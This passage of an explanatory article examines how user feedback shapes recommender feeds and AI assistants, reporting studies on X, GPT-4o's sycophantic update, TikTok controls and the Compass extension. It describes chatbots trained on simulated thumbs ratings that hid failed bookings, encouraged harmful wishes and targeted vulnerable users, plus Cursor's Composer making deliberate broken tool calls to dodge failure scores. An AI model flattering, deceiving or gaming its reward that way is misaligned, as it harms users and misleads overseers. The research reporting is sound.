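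A person's original wishes can also be a poor standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be miserable as one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep pushing him to write.

### Do real feeds change people?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that recommenders can earn more likes by changing their users, though the effects on opinions are mostly small. The clearest evidence comes from X, where Gauthier and colleagues measured political views as well as engagement. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views on policy and current affairs. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president,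 Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party didn't change significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. For people who had switched to the algorithm, even the chronological feed came to contain 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of 60%. The difference between switching the algorithm on and off may also reflect unmeasured differences between people who had chosen the chronological feed and those who had kept the default.

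Following an account is also a one-bit reaction, but it affects what a person sees for months. X's formula gives a predicted follow much more weight than a predicted like. A formula that predicts only immediate reactions can therefore favour posts with lasting effects without calculating those effects.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a narrower change on X. For a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically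 significant. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from a short test in the most heated phase of a US election.

Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but they don't suggest that a feed would earn many more likes by making people more hostile. User tampering requires a feed to influence people and be rewarded for it, and this experiment found evidence only that the feed influenced them.

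Brief exposure seems to do less. Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube, and found that politically slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments can't rule out the slower process that Gauthier and colleagues observed over seven weeks.

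A feed might change users' habits as well as their opinions. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied viewing habits on a large short-video platform. The company wanted people to sleep more, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the promotion ended.

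Luo and colleagues explain this as the discovery of a taste that people already had. In their account, the feed had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The campaign supplied the missing reactions, and the feed then recommended more celebrity content. But some viewers may have acquired the taste during the campaign, and their clicks would have looked much the same.

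### Was any of it planned?

Employees chose the videos in the sleep campaign and wanted people to sleep, so it was certainly not an algorithm's plan to keep them awake. On X, the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts only because they were likely to get immediate reactions. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation requires that the algorithm would have ranked posts differently if they had no effect on users' later opinions, and the experiment can't show whether it would have.

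Researchers can remove such effects in a simulation but not on a live platform, where they could instead look for signs of tampering in the logs. A feed that exploited tampering would repeatedly show people items with low predicted scores, most often where those items raised later engagement. Exploration also involves showing low-scoring items, but this should become less common as the system grows more certain about a person's taste. A tampering policy would keep showing such items even when it could predict almost perfectly that the person would skip them.

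A feed that ranks posts only by predicted immediate reactions, as X's published formula does, has no direct way to give up likes now in order to change a user's tastes and earn more likes later. The risk is greater on platforms that use reinforcement learning to train for long-term engagement, an approach researchers at YouTube and Meta have explored. A company that notices an unplanned change in tastes raising engagement can also start causing it deliberately. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could run carefully designed campaigns to uncover hidden tastes. If a company repeated whichever campaigns raised engagement most, it would also be selecting those that created new tastes, even if nobody intended that.

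## What happens when assistants are trained to win approval?

Assistants trained to win approval usually get more of it, but the training can also teach them to flatter people, hide failures or avoid difficult work. All three have happened, some in working products and some only in simulations. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an assistant tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

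### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

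OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of each user and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

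A modest change in the weight given to predicted thumbs-up ratings can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose, using invented scores, that a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 on both. If the thumbs-up ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.70. If they have 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.68. The two replies tie when the ratings have a third of the weight.

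OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later explanation is more cautious, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much thumbs ratings contributed is unknown. Their use in the April update can't explain everything, because chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were already getting strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). However, OpenAI's first account suggests that thumbs ratings already influenced its training in some form.

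OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

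The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to take hands-on testing more seriously and to let some volunteers try new models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good.

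### What OpenAI has done with feedback since

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain the change. OpenAI wanted to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. It still tracked whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, but people may also return for the flattery.

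For GPT-5, released the same week, OpenAI used a more specific remedy. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in realistic conversations and made that score part of the training reward. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

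These reductions are large, which implies that the GPT-4o version still in use after the rollback remained quite sycophantic. The grader that supplied the training reward may also have measured the results. If so, part of the improvement could be reward hacking, with GPT-5 avoiding only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects.

OpenAI also continued to use user reactions to train GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The training was continuous, and its signals included which responses people preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

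OpenAI then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on responses to users in distress, and cut those that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025)). In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is coming to an end") reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict people when they are wrong.

### Training on simulated thumbs

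OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update doesn't show the effect of thumbs ratings alone. About six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published a controlled experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to win thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad answers.

The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, then used KTO to adjust the model. The updated model began the next round. Another copy of Llama 3 played most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini rated the replies in one setting where Llama wasn't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 128,000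 opening situations.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
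| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The bookings failed because a software tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Sometimes the chatbot kept asking about travel details as if it had never tried to book.

Training continued until approval stopped rising. Williams and colleagues then examined the version with the highest approval, since a company would probably release that one. They measured approval and the rate of risky actions directly from the simulation, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether replies were harmful in other ways. Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

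In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This assumption is reasonable for the booking task, because nobody can see a hidden error, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth.

### How a chatbot singles out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users sensible but had a minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

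Suppose sensible users approve of 80% of responsible replies and 10% of harmful ones, while vulnerable users approve of 20% of responsible replies and 90% of harmful ones. With these invented rates, an assistant wins the most approval by giving responsible replies to sensible users and harmful replies to vulnerable users.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
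| Responsible with everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful with everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Harming all users would sharply lower approval, so training discourages it. Harming only a targeted 2% of users raises approval by 1.4 percentage points, which an A/B test would record as an improvement. The company would see nothing wrong unless it looked at those users separately.

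To target people, the chatbot needs a way to tell them apart. In the simulation, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Training made the chatbot more likely to encourage the vulnerable users and less likely to encourage the others. Given two stories that differed only in these traits, the trained model encouraged the vulnerable user and advised the other responsibly. The chatbot still learned to target vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

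The targeted users already had a weakness for encouragement, so exploiting it, unlike user tampering, doesn't require changing anyone's preferences. Williams and colleagues call exploiting such weaknesses *feedback gaming*.

### Safety training and a second opinion

The obvious remedies helped less than expected. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but the chatbot learned much of the harmful behaviour even when these made up 75% of the data. The average conversation in a safety dataset is probably very different from one in which a vulnerable user asks for encouragement, so the two kinds of training may barely conflict.

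The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried giving the judge a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried turning the rejected conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

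In the booking task, the judge filtered out false claims of success, so the chatbot stopped making them and instead discouraged people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a friend might sensibly ask the same question. In the therapy and politics tasks, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

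Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful, so a company relying on those tests could wrongly conclude that its remedy had worked.

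When the researchers let the trained chatbot write private notes before answering, it almost always used them to justify the harmful reply as good for the user. Training hadn't involved such notes. The notes may not reflect how the model produced its answer, but they suggest that reading a chatbot's reasoning wouldn't reliably expose the problem.

### What holds outside the simulation

Later evidence supports the general warning more than the specific result about targeting vulnerable users. Meta's chatbot learned to say needless goodbyes from real users' heart reactions, and OpenAI believes that users' thumbs ratings probably amplified sycophancy in GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. None of these cases involved a chatbot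 treating a vulnerable minority differently, and a test with real people would be hard to run ethically.

The conditions for targeting exist in products. Williams and colleagues warned that a chatbot's memory could supply the cues for targeting, and OpenAI later found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. But companies train on many signals besides thumbs, and the simulated users in the experiment were designed to reward harm consistently. The experiment shows that it can be enough for 2% of users to behave this way, but nobody knows what share of real users would.

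### Composer's broken tool calls

Coding is a more favourable case, because a programmer can often see whether the answer works. Cursor's Tab model learns from accepted suggestions. The company also trains Composer, a model that edits whole projects on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training loop like Tab's, in which each round takes about five hours, including tests before release.

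In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training raised the rate at which edits stayed in the programmer's code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster. These measures are more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, since people have a practical reason to remove bad code. But the gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The faster responses could also explain some of the drop in complaints.

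Two loopholes also emerged during training. One involved *tool calls*, the structured requests to other software that Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and earns 0. The broken call scores better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt could never do worse.

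The second loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

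This loophole also complicates the A/B result. Users will probably keep a larger share of a model's edits if it avoids risky ones, even if it completes fewer tasks. To rule this out, Cursor would also need to report how many tasks the model completed.

### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to finish their work and will object if it isn't done, so each trick reveals a problem to fix. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

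The difficulty is that last condition. Both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward missed something users wanted. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed programmers, but Cursor had thrown away those examples, so the annoyance couldn't correct the model. Engineers caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. That supports monitoring live products, but it doesn't show that users' reactions alone correct a bad reward.

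The GPT-4o update offers some support for Cursor's argument. OpenAI's automated evaluations had missed the sycophancy, and two days of wide use made it obvious. But users in the A/B test had reacted favourably, so the kind of feedback mattered as much as having real users. Users who complain in writing about flattery can alert a company to a problem that total thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts can hide.

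Users can't expose a trick they don't notice. Ruth would discover a broken tool call within minutes, but might not discover a false flight booking until she reached the airport. A vulnerable person who welcomes bad encouragement may never report it. Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for much everyday coding but weak for the situations that Williams and colleagues simulated.

### Do people rate flattery higher?

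In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared personal advice from 11 AI models with advice from humans and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. In 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

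Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of the endorsing replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | People | Rated quality | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
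|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A company that measured ratings or return visits would favour the chatbot that left people less inclined to apologise. Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't protect them from its influence.

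The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more apologetic. In the live chats, no independent judge had decided who was right, so some participants may have had no reason to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people talked to sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

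The effect on judgment looks weaker when the comparison is the neutral chatbot. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent just as much time with other people. Throughout the study, they found their chatbot more helpful than the neutral group found theirs. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may therefore not remove sycophancy, at least if OpenAI measures satisfaction with the chatbot.

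### Evidence that flattery has limits

Sycophantic advice isn't necessarily worse than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

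The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

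With the more sycophantic version, the gap rose from 29 points to 59. That removed most of the benefit, though people were still no further apart than when they decided alone. They also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. A company that trained for ratings might settle on moderate flattery, because users would dislike more of it but might not give higher ratings for less. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that their average level of sycophancy was similar to the ordinary chatbot's, with no clear rise over time.

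These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. An assistant can flatter Ruth and still give her better investment advice than she would have worked out alone. When she quarrels with her sister, she has fewer facts to check her first view against and more reason to want to be told she was right.

People can usually recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated a highly sycophantic chatbot 2.3 standard deviations above a less sycophantic one on questions about traits such as uncritical agreement. A thumbs rating doesn't record whether the user noticed flattery, and someone who did may still press thumbs up because it was comforting. Users also disagree about whether sycophancy is a fault. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9% of online discussions expressed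 serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, for example that it endorsed bad decisions, while other users valued the chatbot as a form of support.

### When a thumb is good evidence

OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. Wrong answers, ignored instructions and broken code annoy people, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will hear about failures that its own testers would not think to look for.

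A thumbs down can mark a real failure and still teach a chatbot the wrong lesson. In the simulated booking task, the booking had failed and users had good reason to be unhappy. They gave the thumbs down to the message that reported the failure, which taught the chatbot to hide it. An engineer who read the conversation would have repaired the booking tool instead.

The main alternative is to pay people to rate answers. Paid raters have time to check facts and can follow written guidelines, but they don't have Ruth's problem and can't know whether the advice worked for her. Their tastes may also differ from those of users in other countries or professions. Williams and colleagues point out one clear safety advantage of paid ratings. A chatbot normally has no information about the rater, so it can't learn to exploit one person's weaknesses, although it can still learn tricks that work on most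 raters.

How far to trust a thumb depends largely on what the user can check before pressing it.

| Request | What Ruth can judge at once | What she may learn later, if ever |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a line of code | Whether it is the line she wanted | Whether it causes a rare bug |
| Draft a birthday message | Whether she likes the tone | How her friend receives it |
| Explain a medical result | Whether the explanation is clear | Whether it is correct |
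| Book a flight | Whether the chatbot reports success | Whether she has a seat |
| Advise on a quarrel | Whether she feels understood | Whether she treated the other person fairly |

For the first two requests, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down mostly measures whether Ruth got what she asked for. For the others, it measures how the answer looks or feels, which the assistant can improve without improving the answer. Ruth's expertise also matters, since she could judge the medical explanation at once if she were a doctor.

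Longer tasks could make reactions more or less reliable. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours before anyone responds, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since people would judge a complete result. That should help when the result is a program Ruth can run. But she never sees many of the steps in a long task, and if one fails without her knowledge, as the flight booking did, she may give the finished work a thumbs up.

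## Can users control what their reactions teach?

Users can partly control what their reactions teach. On TikTok, skipping videos on a topic or marking them "Not interested" reduces how many appear, but watching the topic again often brings it back. Many people also steer a feed by deliberately liking, skipping or lingering on posts, which can give the platform misleading data about their taste. Newer tools let people say what they want in words, though researchers have tested the two described below on only 15 and 19 people.

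### The TikTok audit

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when two accounts with the same history start to react differently. They ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones and cloned accounts. The app sends TikTok's servers a report of each video the user watches or skips. The researchers recorded one account's reports, altered them to look like they came from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account the same viewing history without playing any videos. When the researchers tested the method, four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos got about as many cooking videos as the original did, and far more than three accounts with no history did.

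The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Cooking made up 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for a baseline account that skipped everything. Betting also made up 44.5% and fitness 38%, each compared with a baseline of 1.5%. A language model classified each video as on or off the topic from the video's text. In an earlier check, the model had missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true share of cooking was probably higher.

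In a separate cooking test, three pairs of clones each went through another 200 videos.

| What the accounts did | Share of cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking videos | 30.5% |
| Skipped every video | 16% |
| Tapped "Not interested" on cooking videos | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. These accounts watched each cooking video before tapping "Not interested", so the tap outweighed the viewing. But TikTok puts the option in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, and some users may never find it.

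Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. In ten of the fifteen runs, "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, they found no significant difference.

### What happens when the user goes back

After 200 videos of skipping or tapping "Not interested", one account in each pair carried on and the other went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that went back saw significantly more of the topic over the next 200 videos.

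| Relapses in five runs | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| After "Not interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts may miss smaller relapses because the test was strict. If the account that carried on saw 10 betting videos, the other account had to see 25 before the difference counted.

An account can also return to a topic only if the feed still shows videos on it. A feed with no history contained about three betting videos in 200, and accounts that had tapped "Not interested" saw few videos on their topic. The button may therefore work better partly because it leaves fewer chances to relapse, which would still help someone trying to quit.

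A relapse is sometimes the right outcome. If Ruth avoids cooking videos for a month and then takes up cooking again, the feed should start showing them again. But if she is trying to stop watching betting videos and gives in one evening, showing her more of them undoes her effort. In the five runs where the topic came back after "Not interested", new viewing had outweighed an explicit request. A user who meant that request as a standing rule would have reason to complain.

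Automated accounts allow a controlled comparison, but they don't behave like people. The test accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything. Each had a single interest and reacted to it consistently, whereas Ruth might mark two videos and give up. She might also have more success than the test accounts if she found a new interest that crowded out the old one. Kaplan and colleagues add that their results don't contradict users who say the button fails, because a measurable drop can still be much smaller than a person expected. TikTok may also have changed the feed since the study.

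### Lingering, searching and staying away

Many people steer their feeds with ordinary behaviour instead of buttons. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 20 ignored or swiped past posts to influence what they were shown, 19 searched for a topic so that the feed would pick it up, 12 closed an app or switched to another for a while, and 4 lingered on posts deliberately. One man spent extra time on snowboarding videos, a new interest, and less on badminton, an old one. Another left an app after a couple of videos about OpenAI had filled his feed with AI content, and saw less of it when he came back.

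Some users preferred swiping because it was quicker than marking a post. One woman avoided "Not interested" because she thought heavy use of it might keep the post from people who needed it. Users' choices also depended on their aim. When they wanted more variety, 24 of the 29 actions they described were ordinary behaviour, mostly searching. When they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, they used buttons in 10 of 12 cases.

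People choose these tactics by guessing how the algorithm works. One interviewee talked loudly about certain topics, believing the app was listening. Another finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Li and colleagues relied only on people's own accounts of what worked, and a feed that changed by chance could have convinced someone that a tactic was effective.

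### Do people react differently when they know the rules?

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a music player they built to test whether people react differently depending on what they think an algorithm learns from. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each had two five-minute listening sessions. Everyone heard songs chosen at random, so better recommendations couldn't explain any difference between groups. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4. People who were told neither fell in between.

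The second group heard nothing about likes, yet gave about three fewer than people with no information. That is hard to explain by the researchers' mention of the buttons, though the mention alone may explain why the first group pressed them. The half of all participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

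Cen and colleagues conclude that people use their reactions to steer the algorithm. If so, information about the algorithm should matter most to people who expect recommendations from it, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this. The counts also don't show that anyone misreported their taste, since the extra likes may all have been sincere.

The survey afterwards gives clearer examples. One person hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like to get more punk. Others held back likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar artists wouldn't fill their feeds. About 47% of participants described some steering in daily life. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions and its totals varied widely between them. The question also suggested examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

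*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users would mostly not behave strategically, partly because people can't work out the consequences of each action. The experiment suggests that they try anyway. The paper also predicted that most steering would be fairly cooperative, and the punk fan's like fits that prediction because it was an attempt to help the system.

### When an instruction looks like a taste

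A deliberately misleading reaction can improve recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) shows this with a service that sorts viewers too crudely. Suppose the service has ten horror films and ten comedies, and Ruth would enjoy eight of the horror films and one comedy. The service recognises only horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the service counts her as someone who likes both because of that one comedy. Half her recommendations are then comedies, and she clicks on 45% of what she sees. If she never clicks on a comedy, the service treats her as a horror fan and she clicks on 80%. She misses the one comedy she would enjoy, but more of her recommendations suit her and the service gets more clicks.

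Those clicks cause problems when the service uses them for something else. Suppose it adds a category for people who like horror and the occasional comedy. Ruth belongs there, but she always skips the comedy, so her clicks place her among people who like only horror. Collecting more of her clicks wouldn't correct this. Cen and colleagues prove that data from users who steer one algorithm can't reliably predict how they would react to another. They also show that a richer set of user categories, which would normally help, can leave the platform worse off.

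Pooling reactions, as Piki does, spreads the problem to other people. When the punk fan swipes "like" on a song he hates, a shared model becomes more likely to recommend it to people with similar taste, who may hate it too. If the platform used that swipe only to find him more punk, the swipe would do what he intended.

Steering can also make A/B test results misleading. A new ranking might get more likes because people enjoy it, or because they dislike it and are trying harder to correct it.

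In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) study the period when a system is still learning a new user's taste. They ran a large online survey in which people reported choosing content to influence later recommendations. They also modelled the process as a game in which the system first commits to a policy and users then choose what to watch or play with that policy in mind. Users can gain by exaggerating what sets them apart. For example, if Ruth likes both a chart hit and obscure folk music, she skips the hit because playing it could make her look like everyone else.

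One remedy is to tell users that the system won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes, according to an abstract for a talk on this work at the Linde Institute. Ruth could then play the hit without worrying about how it would affect her recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback, so that people have less reason to disguise their taste. If Ruth could tell the service that she mostly wants horror, she could click on the comedy too.

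### Compass

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension that gives people such a channel on YouTube Shorts. Ruth might enter "science facts" under "See more" and "video games" under "Avoid". A language model expands each entry into a short list of what it covers. As she browses, the extension checks the videos YouTube has queued. Another model describes each video from its title, other text and three still images, and the system compares that description with her entries.

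If a match is uncertain, Compass asks the user whether the video is the kind they meant and updates the entry. If they dislike a gaming clip after watching several, it offers to add gaming to their "Avoid" list. It also occasionally summarises what they have been watching.

Compass removes videos that match an "Avoid" entry before Ruth sees them. When videos matching a "See more" entry fall below 6% of her feed over 48 hours, it searches for some in a background tab, then watches and likes them on her behalf. If YouTube's algorithm is slow to respond, Compass inserts matching videos itself. Compass therefore automates the steering people already do by hand. YouTube receives likes for videos Ruth never saw, which could distort any other model trained on those likes.

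In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version, each for up to five half-hour sessions. The simpler version also accepted written preferences, filtered unwanted videos and steered YouTube once for each new "See more" entry. After that, people had to open a separate page to revise an entry or steer the feed again.

| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching "See more" entries | 49.3% | 20.3% |
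| Share of watch time spent on them | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Revisions to entries, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The gap of 29 percentage points in wanted videos is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 15 people. Its size is much less certain, since the results are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 10 to 48 points. The trial was too small to be informative about smaller effects. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how many unwanted videos they saw.

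The trial also can't separate the effects of reflection and automation. Compass ran its background steering about 21 times per person, compared with six for the simpler version, and inserted 107 videos directly. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the steering. A version that steered and inserted videos without asking Ruth anything might have done nearly as well at first, though it would have missed her later corrections.

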